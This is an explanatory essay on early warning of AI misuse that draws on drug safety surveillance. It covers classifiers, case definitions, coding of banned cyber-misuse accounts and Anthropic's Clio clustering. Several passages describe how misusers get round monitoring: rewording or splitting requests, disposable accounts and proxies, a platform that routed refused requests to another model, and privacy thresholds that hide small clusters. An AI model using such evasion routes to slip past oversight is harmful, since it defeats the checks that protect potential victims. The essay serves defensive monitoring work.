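# Early warning of emerging misuse in deployed AI, with lessons from drug safety surveillance

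## How drug safety surveillance works, and how AI misuse differs

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines for harm after they go on sale. Governments began to organise it in the 1960s, after a disaster showed that trials before approval are too small to reveal every serious harm.

AI providers, the companies that run AI models and offer them to users directly or through other firms, now face a version of the same problem. A small share of users misuse these models, meaning they deliberately use them to cause harm or to break the provider's rules. Providers build detectors for the kinds of misuse they know about. Emerging misuse is a kind that is new or newly growing, and that existing detectors weren't designed to find. It begins as a few cases in an enormous volume of legitimate use, much as a rare side effect first appears in a few of the many patients who take a drug. Drug regulators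 have spent some sixty years developing ways to notice such cases early, and researchers have measured how often those methods work. Only some of this work transfers to AI, mainly because people who misuse AI may try to hide it, unlike patients with side effects.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Few people have taken a new medicine by the time it reaches the market. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, examined 498 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023 and counted the people who had received at least one dose of each before approval. The median was 1,787 people for ordinary medicines and 333 for medicines for rare diseases. The median across all the medicines fell from about 1,900 in 2011 to generally below 900 from 2017 onwards.

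If none of those 1,787 people suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/1,787, or 1 in 600, with 95% confidence. Suppose the harm affects each patient independently with probability p. The chance that n patients all escape it is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. If the true rate were higher than that, a trial of this size would find no cases less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credit the formula to Hanley and give it as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for any n above 30. They were writing for surgeons, some of whom had begun to claim zero deaths for their new keyhole operations.

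If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or up to 1,000 cases if a million people then take the drug. For the median ordinary medicine in the European count, this upper limit is about 1 in 600, and for the median rare-disease medicine it is 1 in 111. INHN's *Regulatory requirements for investigational treatment exposure in development programs*, from a network for the history of psychiatric drugs, quotes 1995 guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which did not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients.

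The arithmetic is the same for AI. A provider that runs 10,000 test conversations without a failure, such as the model helping with something it should refuse, can conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. At 100 million conversations a day, there could still be up to 30,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the provider would need 300 million tests without a failure, which is equal to three days of real traffic.

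But this holds only if the tests resemble real use, and for misuse they mostly don't. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) points out that trials tend to leave out the very young, the very old, and people with other illnesses or other prescriptions. The problem is worse for misuse because misusers deliberately look for a prompt that works, while no trial participant looks for a dose that will injure them. Anyone who finds such a prompt can use it a thousand times and pass it on. So the limit of 3 in 10,000 may be much too low if misusers think of something the testers didn't. It may also be much too high, since testers often attack a model harder than the average user would. The 30,000 is therefore a rough guide to scale, not a forecast.

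### Thalidomide and the start of organised reporting

Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1956 as a sedative and a treatment for morning sickness, and more than 50 countries adopted it. By 1959 German doctors were seeing cases of phocomelia, a rare malformation that leaves a baby's limbs severely shortened or missing. Individual doctors linked it to the drug two years later. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, wrote to *The Lancet*. He had observed malformations in up to 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide, compared with the usual 1.5%, according to *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance*. In Germany, Dr Lenz raised the same suspicion at a paediatric meeting. *Pharmacovigilance and bioethics* reports that about 12,000 infants were affected, of whom 40% died. The United States had few cases because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, found the safety data insufficient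 and withheld approval.

The effect was easier to notice because it was so large and so strange. A doctor working from memory can notice a jump from 1.5% to 20%, but not a rise from 1.5% to 1.7%. If millions of people take the drug, the smaller rise still injures thousands of them, and detecting it requires pooling observations from many doctors.

In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA, according to the history of American reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) founded an international monitoring programme with ten member countries, which had grown to 165 members by 2019, as reported in *WHODrug*.

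### The path of one report

Suppose a patient in the United States starts a new painkiller and has liver failure three weeks later. The patient or their doctor may report this, but neither has to. An unprompted report like this is called a spontaneous report. It can go to the manufacturer or directly to the FDA through a programme called MedWatch. A manufacturer that receives one must send it to the FDA within a legal deadline. FDA's *The Public’s Stake in Adverse Event Reporting* calls spontaneous reporting the principal way of detecting rare but serious harms.

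A good report gives the drug, dose, dates and batch number, describes the reaction and how it ended, and lists the patient's other medicines. Coders then translate the description into terms from MedDRA, a standard medical vocabulary, so that one search finds reports of both "liver failure" and "hepatic failure".

The report next enters a database. For years the US database was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the name most published research uses. In March 2026 the FDA launched its successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year on products ranging from vaccines to pet food. The European Union has EudraVigilance, and the WHO programme has VigiBase, which collects reports from member countries. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) reports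 that VigiBase held 42.4 million reports and FAERS 26.3 million at the end of 2025. After duplicates were removed, VigiBase contained more than half of the reports in FAERS, so a pattern that appears in both may come from the same patients and not be independent confirmation.

The databases also differ in who sends reports. Excluding reports on COVID-19 vaccines, consumers sent 53% of the FAERS reports that named a type of reporter, and physicians sent 25%. In Japan's database, physicians sent 70%. The number of reports therefore depends on a country's reporting habits as well as its medicines.

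Drug regulators search for signals, which are pieces of information that suggest a new harm, or a new aspect of a known one, and are strong enough to investigate but are not proof. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) records that the database received 1.77 million reports that year, on about 1.13 million individual cases. Staff at the agency and in national regulators screened them with the help of 14,555 statistical summaries. The agency examined 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the EU's expert safety committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. Of these 60, 26 led to new wording in the official product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, one led to a formal review of the medicine, and 21 were still open at the end of the year. The 1,201 cover only medicines with an EU-wide licence and the 60 cover all medicines, so the two figures are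 not directly comparable. Even so, screening reduces the reports to far fewer signals, and people do most of that work.

The hard part of that work is establishing cause. People who take no medicine also have strokes and heart attacks, so a report of a stroke after someone takes a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused it. An uncommon and unexpected event soon after the first dose is much stronger evidence, and a few such reports can be enough to act on. The FDA received four reports of a serious bone marrow condition within four months of approving the antibiotic linezolid in 2000, and a warning was added to the drug's label. The painkiller bromfenac came off the market in 1998, within months of its approval, after reports of severe and often fatal liver injury. Doctors can also test for cause directly by stopping the drug to see whether the reaction goes away or, more rarely because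 of the risk, giving it again to see whether the reaction comes back.

### What a provider does instead

A provider's monitoring is also a chain. The details vary from company to company, but the outline is roughly as follows.

The provider logs what users type and what the model answers, together with account data such as payment details and network addresses. Some business customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs. Classifiers, which are models trained to recognise particular kinds of content, score the conversations, often while they are still in progress. A high score may block the answer or put the account in a queue for review. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI model, looks at the account's whole history, because two hundred odd questions over a weekend are stronger evidence of misuse than one. If the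 account looks suspicious, investigators search for others that share its payment card or unusual phrasing, and try to work out what the users are trying to do. The provider usually bans the accounts. It may also warn other companies or the police, and use the case to train a better classifier.

The classifier is the weakest part of detecting emerging misuse. McBride could describe and report a harm that was on no list of side effects, but a classifier mostly finds what its builders trained it to find. If a new kind of misuse doesn't resemble an old one, the classifier misses it and no reviewer opens the account.

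### An older comparison, about a different problem

The idea of borrowing from drug safety to monitor AI dates back to at least 2021, when Peter Embí, a specialist in medical informatics, proposed the word "algorithmovigilance". Embí (2024) defines it as the methods for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the "adverse effects of algorithms in health care". He worried that a medical algorithm that works well in one hospital can do harm in another, where the data, setting and staff are different, and that the harm may fall unequally on different groups of patients.

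Balendran and colleagues extended the comparison by proposing a medical AI counterpart for each part of drug safety practice: studies after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, tests of causation, and warnings to doctors and patients. For example, a doctor may stop a drug to see whether the reaction fades. For AI, engineers would try to reproduce the error and then remove components of the system one at a time until they found the cause.

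Both dealt with faults, where a system fails people who are using it in good faith. Everyone in the hospital wants such errors found, and the main obstacle is that busy staff don't report them. Gailmard and colleagues give more attention to deliberate misuse, which they count among the risks that may appear only after release, and they propose adverse event reporting for AI in general. But they focus on what companies and users should tell a government. How a provider could detect the misuse in the first place is a separate problem, and the analogy with medicines fits it less well.

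### The main differences

A drug report starts with a harm and works back to a suspected cause, whereas an AI provider's record starts with a conversation, and any harm happens elsewhere. For example, the provider may see a user ask for forty versions of an email from a bank, but not the pensioner who answers one of them. Victims, the police or security firms sometimes report the damage, but the provider can't rely on hearing about it. It can usually count attempts but has to guess how much harm they caused, so it is hard to tell which of two new kinds of misuse is more serious.

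Another difference is that a drug regulator has to decide whether a medicine caused the harm, while an AI provider has to decide what the user intended. A security analyst and a criminal can ask the same question about the same malware in nearly the same words. Stopping a drug can help show whether it caused the harm, but no equivalent test reveals a user's intentions. Rerunning the prompt only shows what the model will do, which is useful for fixing the model.

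Probably the deepest difference is that misusers can adapt to surveillance, whereas a side effect does not change because a regulator is looking for it. Misusers who lose an account can open another, reword their requests, split a task into harmless-looking pieces or move to a different provider. When reports of a drug reaction fall while sales and reporting habits stay the same, regulators can often infer that the reaction has probably become rarer. A fall in an AI provider's detections is harder to interpret, because the misuse may have stopped or the misusers may have learned what triggers the classifier.

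AI models also change faster than drugs. A molecule stays the same for decades, so reports from 2005 and 2025 can count towards the same signal. AI providers replace or update their models within months, and evidence about the old model applies only partly to the new one. If a drug-style method needed three years of reports, the model it was assessing would be gone by the time it produced a result. Providers can partly compensate by acting quickly. Balendran and colleagues note that AI systems are inherently easier to update than drugs. A provider can ban an account or adjust a classifier the same day, whereas a medicines regulator often has to change the wording of a leaflet and rely on doctors to read it.

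AI providers are clearly better off than drug safety researchers in one respect, because they can measure exposure, the amount of use in which a harm could have occurred. Spontaneous reports of drug harms don't include it. Four reports of bone marrow trouble might come from ten thousand patients or from a million, so researchers have had to invent statistics that don't need a denominator. A provider runs the system on its own computers and can count every conversation and account. It can divide the cases it has found by the use in which they arose to get an actual rate. That rate covers only detected cases, and it depends on whether the provider divides by conversations, accounts or something else.

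## What a provider records and counts

Before a provider can divide cases by use, it has to decide what counts as one case. Suppose someone spends a weekend getting a model's help with a fake bank website. They send 200 messages from three accounts, pay for all three with the same card, and trigger a classifier 40 times. The provider could count 40 cases if it counts classifier hits, three if it counts accounts, or one if it counts people. If the person works for a gang with 50 more accounts, their activity may be only part of a larger case. A case definition is the written rule for what to count. Without one, two analysts at the same company could each count correctly and still report totals for the same month that differ by a factor of 40.

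### Where the records come from

Most of the raw data is classifier flags. Microsoft has published a fairly detailed description of how it handles them in Azure OpenAI, a cloud service through which businesses build products on OpenAI's models. Classifiers check prompts and answers for harmful text and images, and give each hit a category and a severity. Other software then scores each customer's overall pattern of use. The score rises if harmful content is frequent or severe, or if the customer seems to be acting on purpose, for example by repeatedly trying jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Flagged material may then be reviewed, normally by another AI model, and by an authorised employee if the model's confidence is too low. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing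 access.

Any count from this process depends on how Microsoft runs it. Microsoft sends only a sample of a suspicious customer's prompts and answers to review, so a bigger sample could confirm more cases from the same amount of abuse. Each customer is a business, which may have a million users. Microsoft offers these businesses a dashboard with an abuse score for each user, but it works only if the business sends a user ID with its requests. Without the IDs, it is hard to tell whether abuse comes from one determined user or many careless ones.

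Microsoft's dashboard has charts for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence, but no separate chart for fraud. Even if it had one, the text of a conversation might not reveal fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised the service as fully human, although Anthropic's model, Claude, played most of the people users met. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the deception.

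Account data fills part of that gap. Payment cards, email addresses, network addresses and sudden jumps in activity can show that accounts are linked, but not what their owners intend. In one campaign, Anthropic found nearly 5,000 accounts using disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from ordinary homes. Each is weak evidence on its own, because many honest customers also want privacy.

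Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes using a model to summarise each interaction and then analyse the summaries for accounts whose behaviour seems harmful only in aggregate, such as one that mass-produces political comments. Anthropic also clusters conversations by topic, which helps more with finding new kinds of misuse than with counting known ones. To detect child abuse images, it compares a digital fingerprint of each uploaded image with databases of known images. A match is strong evidence, but this method can't detect images that aren't in the databases.

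Complaints and tips come from people who noticed something themselves. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports alongside the company's own detection. A complaint can show what happened in a conversation or on an account, but many victims of misuse aren't users and don't know which model was involved. A tip from another company is the closest equivalent to a spontaneous drug report, because that company may have seen a scam reach its targets. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and led to a Cambodia-based group running investment, romance and gambling scams. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* also says that some of its leads come from outside partners and open sources.

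Human reports matter even where automatic monitoring is good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were production incidents (problems in running services), so the share for misuse could be quite different. A provider should record where each case came from, because a jump in tips may mean only that a partner has hired more investigators.

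### Giving the same thing the same name

MedDRA, the vocabulary for coding drug reports, is a five-level hierarchy. Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?* gives the example of a patient who feels "queasy". The coder enters the preferred term, "Nausea", which falls under "Nausea and vomiting symptoms", then "Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms", then "Gastrointestinal disorders". Preferred terms are the usual unit of analysis, and Australia's drug regulator, the TGA, uses them in its public database. An older version of MedDRA had 81,812 terms at the lowest level, 24,289 preferred terms and 26 organ classes at the top, according to *Placebo-Related Adverse Events in Rheumatoid Arthritis*.

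Coders sometimes disagree about how to classify the same event. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials*, a systematic review, found only one study that had compared coders, and its two coders chose different preferred terms for 12% of events. The review also warns that a finer vocabulary can hide a signal. If eight patients have the same liver injury but the analyst sees two reports under each of four terms, the analyst may miss the pattern.

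Regrouping the terms helps, but the groups follow organ systems. Anaphylactic shock can involve the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs at once, and *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* notes that a single group is not always enough for such a condition. Analysts therefore have to compile a list of relevant terms before they run any statistics.

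AI misuse has several competing classification schemes and no standard vocabulary like MedDRA. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts one taxonomy that sorts incidents by the harm they caused, another by technical cause, and two from MIT. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. They worry less about the variety of taxonomies, which answer different questions, than about inconsistent definitions of an incident. For example, the EU's AI Act counts only harm that has happened, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near misses. Most of what a provider sees is attempts, so its definition of an incident could determine whether it counts thousands of cases or a handful.

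The variety makes early warning harder, though, because analysts can see a trend only if they code this month's cases the way they coded last year's. Yet a scheme that never changes becomes outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

### Coding 832 banned accounts

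Cybersecurity does have a shared scheme, MITRE ATT&CK, which is a public catalogue of what attackers do. It lists 14 tactics, which are aims such as getting into a network or stealing data, and hundreds of techniques for achieving them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) used it to code 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company produced a summary of each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This yielded 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

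Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) had used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a compromised network. Lateral movement looks even rarer as a share of observations, at 0.7%. The 54 accounts averaged 56.4 on Anthropic's 100-point risk score, compared with 46.8 for all 832.

Anthropic's score adds together the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. With addition, someone who has built working malware still scores highly even if investigators know of no victim. That suits early warning, when there may be no known victim yet. However, the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

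The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues read this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic also banned more accounts than the 832 in the study, which included only those with enough detail to classify, so the sample may not be typical of attackers. Busy accounts probably leave more detail, and 80% of those in the study had misused Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

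ATT&CK lists the separate steps of an attack but has no code for an AI system stringing them together, the behaviour that worried Anthropic most. As with anaphylaxis, the pattern that matters is spread across several categories. In November 2025 the company disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude broke into government and infrastructure targets with little human direction. The group behind it received the maximum risk score of 100. But it had used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts had used more than 30. The group stood out for its scaffolding, the software it had built around the model so that Claude could move from one stage to the next and decide for itself what to do.

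All 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category, but this probably isn't evidence that ATT&CK's coverage is complete. The analysts were extracting techniques to match them to a list of techniques, so they were unlikely to record other kinds of behaviour. An easy precaution would be to add a free-text field for anything that seems important but has no code, and to have someone read the entries every month.

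Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the company is discussing additions to the catalogue with MITRE. New codes would again make trends hard to interpret, because a count of "AI-run attacks" will start at zero on the day the code is added unless someone recodes the old cases.

### Messages, accounts and actors

The dating-app operation sent about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, at least 25,000 people who talked to them, and one operator. A larger case involved unauthorized distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs without permission. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, who used thousands of fraudulent accounts. The second case is about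 64 times as large as the first when measured in messages, but each counts as one actor.

Message counts measure volume, and account counts measure the work of enforcement. For spotting emerging misuse, the number of independent actors is probably the most informative count, for the same reason that a drug regulator cares whether five reports concern five patients or one. If five unconnected people start asking for the same strange thing in one month, that suggests a method is spreading, whereas five thousand accounts with one owner may only mean that the owner has automated account creation.

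Actors are the hardest unit to count because someone has to decide which accounts belong together. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) groups ChatGPT accounts into two "clusters" and treats each as a campaign. A social media account tied to one cluster had also posted images shared by an earlier operation, but OpenAI judged this too little to prove a connection. An analyst who merged that cluster with the earlier operation would count one campaign fewer based on a guess. It seems better to record the possible link and count campaigns both with and without the merger.

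Public totals usually use simpler units. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported 2.94 million enforcement actions against 1.78 million different accounts in the United States in the second half of 2025. Adding up the accounts listed under each rule gives more than 2 million, because the same account can break several rules. Any of these figures could be far from the number of offenders.

Anthropic's totals are an example of a series in which the unit or the counting rules changed partway through. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024. The next figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the same page.

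| Period | Accounts banned | Rules cited for bans | Child-safety count |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | Usage policy | 613 pieces of content |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions | 5,005 pieces of content |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | Usage policy, terms of service, supported regions | 15,079 reports |

The apparent 25-fold rise in Anthropic's child-safety figures over a year is hard to interpret. Anthropic described only fingerprint matching in the first period, had added classifiers by the second, and in the third switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. The ban totals are equally hard to interpret, because a student who opens an account from an unsupported country counts the same as someone writing ransomware. The cited rules didn't change between the last two periods, so they can't explain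 the nearly eightfold jump in bans. Resellers who open accounts by the thousand might explain it, but the total doesn't show how many of the banned accounts were theirs.

### Asking a question that has a denominator

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) offers a template called SORT for avoiding such confusion. The analyst names a subject (who or what is at risk), an opportunity (what exposes them to the harm), a risk event (the harm to count) and a timeframe. The question is then always how many risk events happened per period among subjects who had the opportunity. The first two parts define exposure, and the third is in effect a case definition. The analyst estimates harm and exposure separately, using direct measurements if they exist and otherwise partial sources or expert judgement. If a plausible range spans more than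 a factor of 100, the analyst declines to answer.

Their main case study concerns chatbots and self-harm. This mostly involves models failing their users rather than misuse, but the counting problems are the same. They asked in how many US conversations per year a user was seeking support and the chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them.

The count began with the AI Incident Database, where a language model picked out matching records and estimated how many instances of harm each described. It found two records for 2024, both about individual suicides, for a total of 2 instances of harm. For 2025 it found 12 records, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 instances.

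Six of the 12 records concerned individual people and three described safety tests. The other three were aggregate statements, and two of these produced almost the entire jump. One was an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. The other was a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. The tool counted these users as cases of harm, but a user who brings such thoughts to a chatbot is only an opportunity for the risk event, which is a bad reply.

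A second database, run by the OECD, had 8 matching records for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After Mengesha and colleagues removed aggregate statements and duplicates, three cases remained for 2025. They involved four people harmed, compared with one person in 2024. Recorded harm therefore rose fourfold in this database and at least 5,000-fold in the other. A case definition would have prevented most of this discrepancy by keeping individual cases, tests and aggregate statements in separate columns, without a combined total.

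News reports can't show how often a chatbot replies badly in private, so Mengesha and colleagues also built an estimate from other sources. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to estimated US users of all chatbots gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that 60% of replies were bad until July 2025, 20% for the next two months and 8% after that. Multiplying by these shares gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of harmful conversations grew by a factor of 1.7 while the total tripled, so the harmful share fell from about 60% to 33%.

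They call this pattern "mitigating" and give it a probability of 59%. The direction is believable, but the fall in the rate isn't an independent finding. They calculated harm as exposure times the share of bad replies, so dividing harm by exposure gives back that share. The share comes from OpenAI's own evaluations of its models on "challenging" conversations. If those conversations are harder than typical ones, or if other companies' models improved less, the true rates could be quite different.

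They had more trouble with deliberate harm. They could not classify their cases on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't disclose what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. A provider is better placed because it sees many of the attempts and can count the wider use they are part of.

Suppose a provider flags accounts that ask its coding agent for help with lateral movement. In January it flags 200 accounts in 10 million coding sessions, and in June it flags 400 in 30 million. The number of flagged accounts has doubled, but because use has tripled, the rate has fallen by a third, from 20 per million sessions to about 13.

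Now suppose the number of accounts using the agent grew only from 1 million to 1.5 million, and each account ran more sessions. The rate per million accounts has then risen by a third, from 200 to 267. This is the better answer because the question was about accounts. The provider should have chosen its denominator before looking at the results. The absolute number has still doubled, which is what matters to anyone whose network is under attack.

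Exposure also means something different for misuse than for medicines. If a million more patients take a drug that injures 1 in 10,000, about 100 more will be injured. A million accountants signing up for a chatbot would add almost no malware, but the rate per account would fall and the service would appear safer. A narrower denominator, such as sessions that involve network administration, reduces this effect without removing it. Providers therefore need to watch the count as well as the rate. For both measures, someone must define the risk event first, so providers can't use a SORT question to find a kind of misuse that nobody has thought of.

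## Finding kinds of misuse that nobody has named

Anthropic built its biology classifier to keep novices from getting help with known biological weapons. In 2026 the company investigated two researchers who were using Claude to work on toxins. One had built an atlas of venom molecules and software for optimising them, and the other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme. The classifier let most of this work through, as Anthropic had intended, because the compounds were new and could have become either medicines or poisons. Anthropic doesn't claim that either researcher meant harm, but a malicious user could have exploited the same gap. Finding misuse that a classifier wasn't trained to recognise requires a different method.

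### Reading one case closely

The oldest method in drug safety is to read the reports one at a time. An assessor uses the dates, doses and other details in each report to rule out possible causes. For instance, if a patient's liver was failing before the first tablet, the drug didn't start the liver failure.

How many reports are enough depends on how common the condition is among people who don't take the drug. Suppose 10,000 people take a new medicine for a month. If the condition strikes one person in a million each year, we would expect 0.0008 cases by chance, so even one is surprising and three are almost certainly not a coincidence. If it strikes three people in a thousand each year, we would expect 2.5 cases by chance, so three reports are very weak evidence that the drug is the cause.

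Among drug signals published between 1986 and 2020, those based on well-documented reports were also published sooner, a median of two to three years after the first report, compared with eight to ten years for the others. Better documentation may not fully explain the difference, since doctors probably write more about a case that already alarms them.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also keeps a list of about 60 designated medical events, which are inherently serious conditions that medicines often cause. EMA's *Signal management* calls the list a "safety net". Assessors use it to pick out reports that deserve attention whatever the statistics show, so a single report can be enough to start a review. The list leaves out conditions that are common in the general population, for which one report would mean little. The list seems to have had little effect so far. Published signals about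 designated events were based on a median of 15 reports, compared with 20 for other events, and took about as long to appear.

A provider could keep a similar list of harms so serious that a person reviews every attempt. Each entry would have to describe something rare in legitimate use. At 100 million conversations a day, an entry that matched one conversation in a million would produce 100 reviews a day.

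Such a list can contain only harms that somebody has already named, but following up a case may reveal an unfamiliar way of pursuing one of them. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. A military institute was to carry out the proposed research, which would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that affect how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic could have closed the case because the classifier had blocked every exchange, but it investigated and found a platform that a count of blocked requests would not have revealed. The platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, and its developers had built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

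An AI case can be better documented than most drug reports, because the provider may have the whole conversation and the account's history. But these records usually don't show the outcome or what the user intended. The chikungunya platform also sent traffic through a service with zero data retention, which leaves an investigator with almost nothing to read.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading raw transcripts before automating anything. It also suggests giving any model that sorts transcripts an "other" category, with an explanation for each entry, to capture patterns that the existing categories don't cover. The guide is mainly for people who test models, who can read whatever their tests produce. A provider's logs, however, contain its customers' private conversations, far too many for people to read.

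### How Clio groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's attempt to get round both problems. The system, also called Clio, has AI models read the conversations and shows analysts only the patterns. If a user asks Claude for fifty search keywords about payday loans, for example, Clio processes the conversation as follows.

1. **Facet extraction.** A small, cheap model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences and without names. Here it might write that the user wanted search keywords for a loan website. Clio calls each such attribute a facet. Some, like the number of messages, need no model.
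2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers, which act as coordinates. Summaries with similar meanings end up close together, even if they share few words.
3. **Clustering.** An algorithm called k-means divides the conversations into k groups. It places k centre points, assigns each conversation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until little changes.
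4. **Description.** A stronger model reads 50 random summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside it. It then writes a short name and a two-sentence description that set the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. **Hierarchy.** There can be thousands of clusters, so a model sorts them under broader headings, and those under broader ones still. An analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to "write search keywords for loan websites".

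The models that write Clio's summaries and cluster descriptions have instructions to leave out private details. Clio also drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a final model removes descriptions that could still identify someone. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information by Anthropic's scale, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions.

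What Clio can find depends largely on the question it is given. Asking what users want groups all the keyword requests together, while asking how they write their prompts might group accounts that use the same script. Nobody knows in advance which question will reveal a new kind of misuse, so it makes sense to run several on the same data. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

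### How well it works

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated on 20 known topics. Clio's clusters ended up under the right topic 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, which covered 18 harmful topics such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers attribute this partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which affected both the test conversations and Clio's handling of them. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

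Both tests measure how well Clio sorts conversations into large topics that the testers chose beforehand. A harder test, and one more relevant to early warning, would be to hide ten conversations about a new kind of misuse among 100,000 ordinary ones and see whether an analyst using Clio notices them.

Clio has helped Anthropic find real misuse. It showed a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were automated and working together to produce search-engine spam. Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexually explicit role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Simple text matching would have missed several of these attempts because their formats varied.

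Anthropic also runs Clio when it expects that people may use its models in ways it hasn't foreseen. In October 2024 it released a model that could operate a computer, and it then clustered a large sample of the conversations in which Claude did so. Before that year's US elections, it had a model pick out conversations about politics and then clustered those. Most of the election activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned.

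Clio can also show what a classifier misses. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. A cluster with a high rating and few flags probably contains something the classifiers miss, such as translations of sexually explicit text. All these examples broke rules that Anthropic already had, so they are good evidence that Clio can reveal unfamiliar methods but weaker evidence that it can reveal unfamiliar harms.

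By 2026 Anthropic had renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. They received descriptions and counts but not the conversations themselves. They studied how people work with AI, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves, but some clusters revealed misuse. Anthropic passes such clusters to its safeguards team.

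The pilot also revealed a source of false leads. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model required to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small. When those answers are clustered, ordinary use looks harmful. Anthropic recommends allowing the answer "nothing notable". Analysts looking for unknown misuse are especially likely to leave that option out, because the obvious question to ask is "what is wrong here?"

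### Six accounts and a threshold of 25

According to Anthropic, Clio's thresholds make each insight represent "a meaningful diversity of users". This protects privacy, because the description of a cluster with only three accounts might reveal who the users were. But a new kind of misuse also starts with only a few accounts, so the thresholds may hide it.

Suppose Clio drops clusters with fewer than 25 accounts, and six people have discovered a new way to make Claude help with blackmail. Even if Clio grouped their conversations perfectly, it would drop the cluster. If the number of accounts doubled every month, a monthly run would first show the cluster after three months, when there were 48 accounts.

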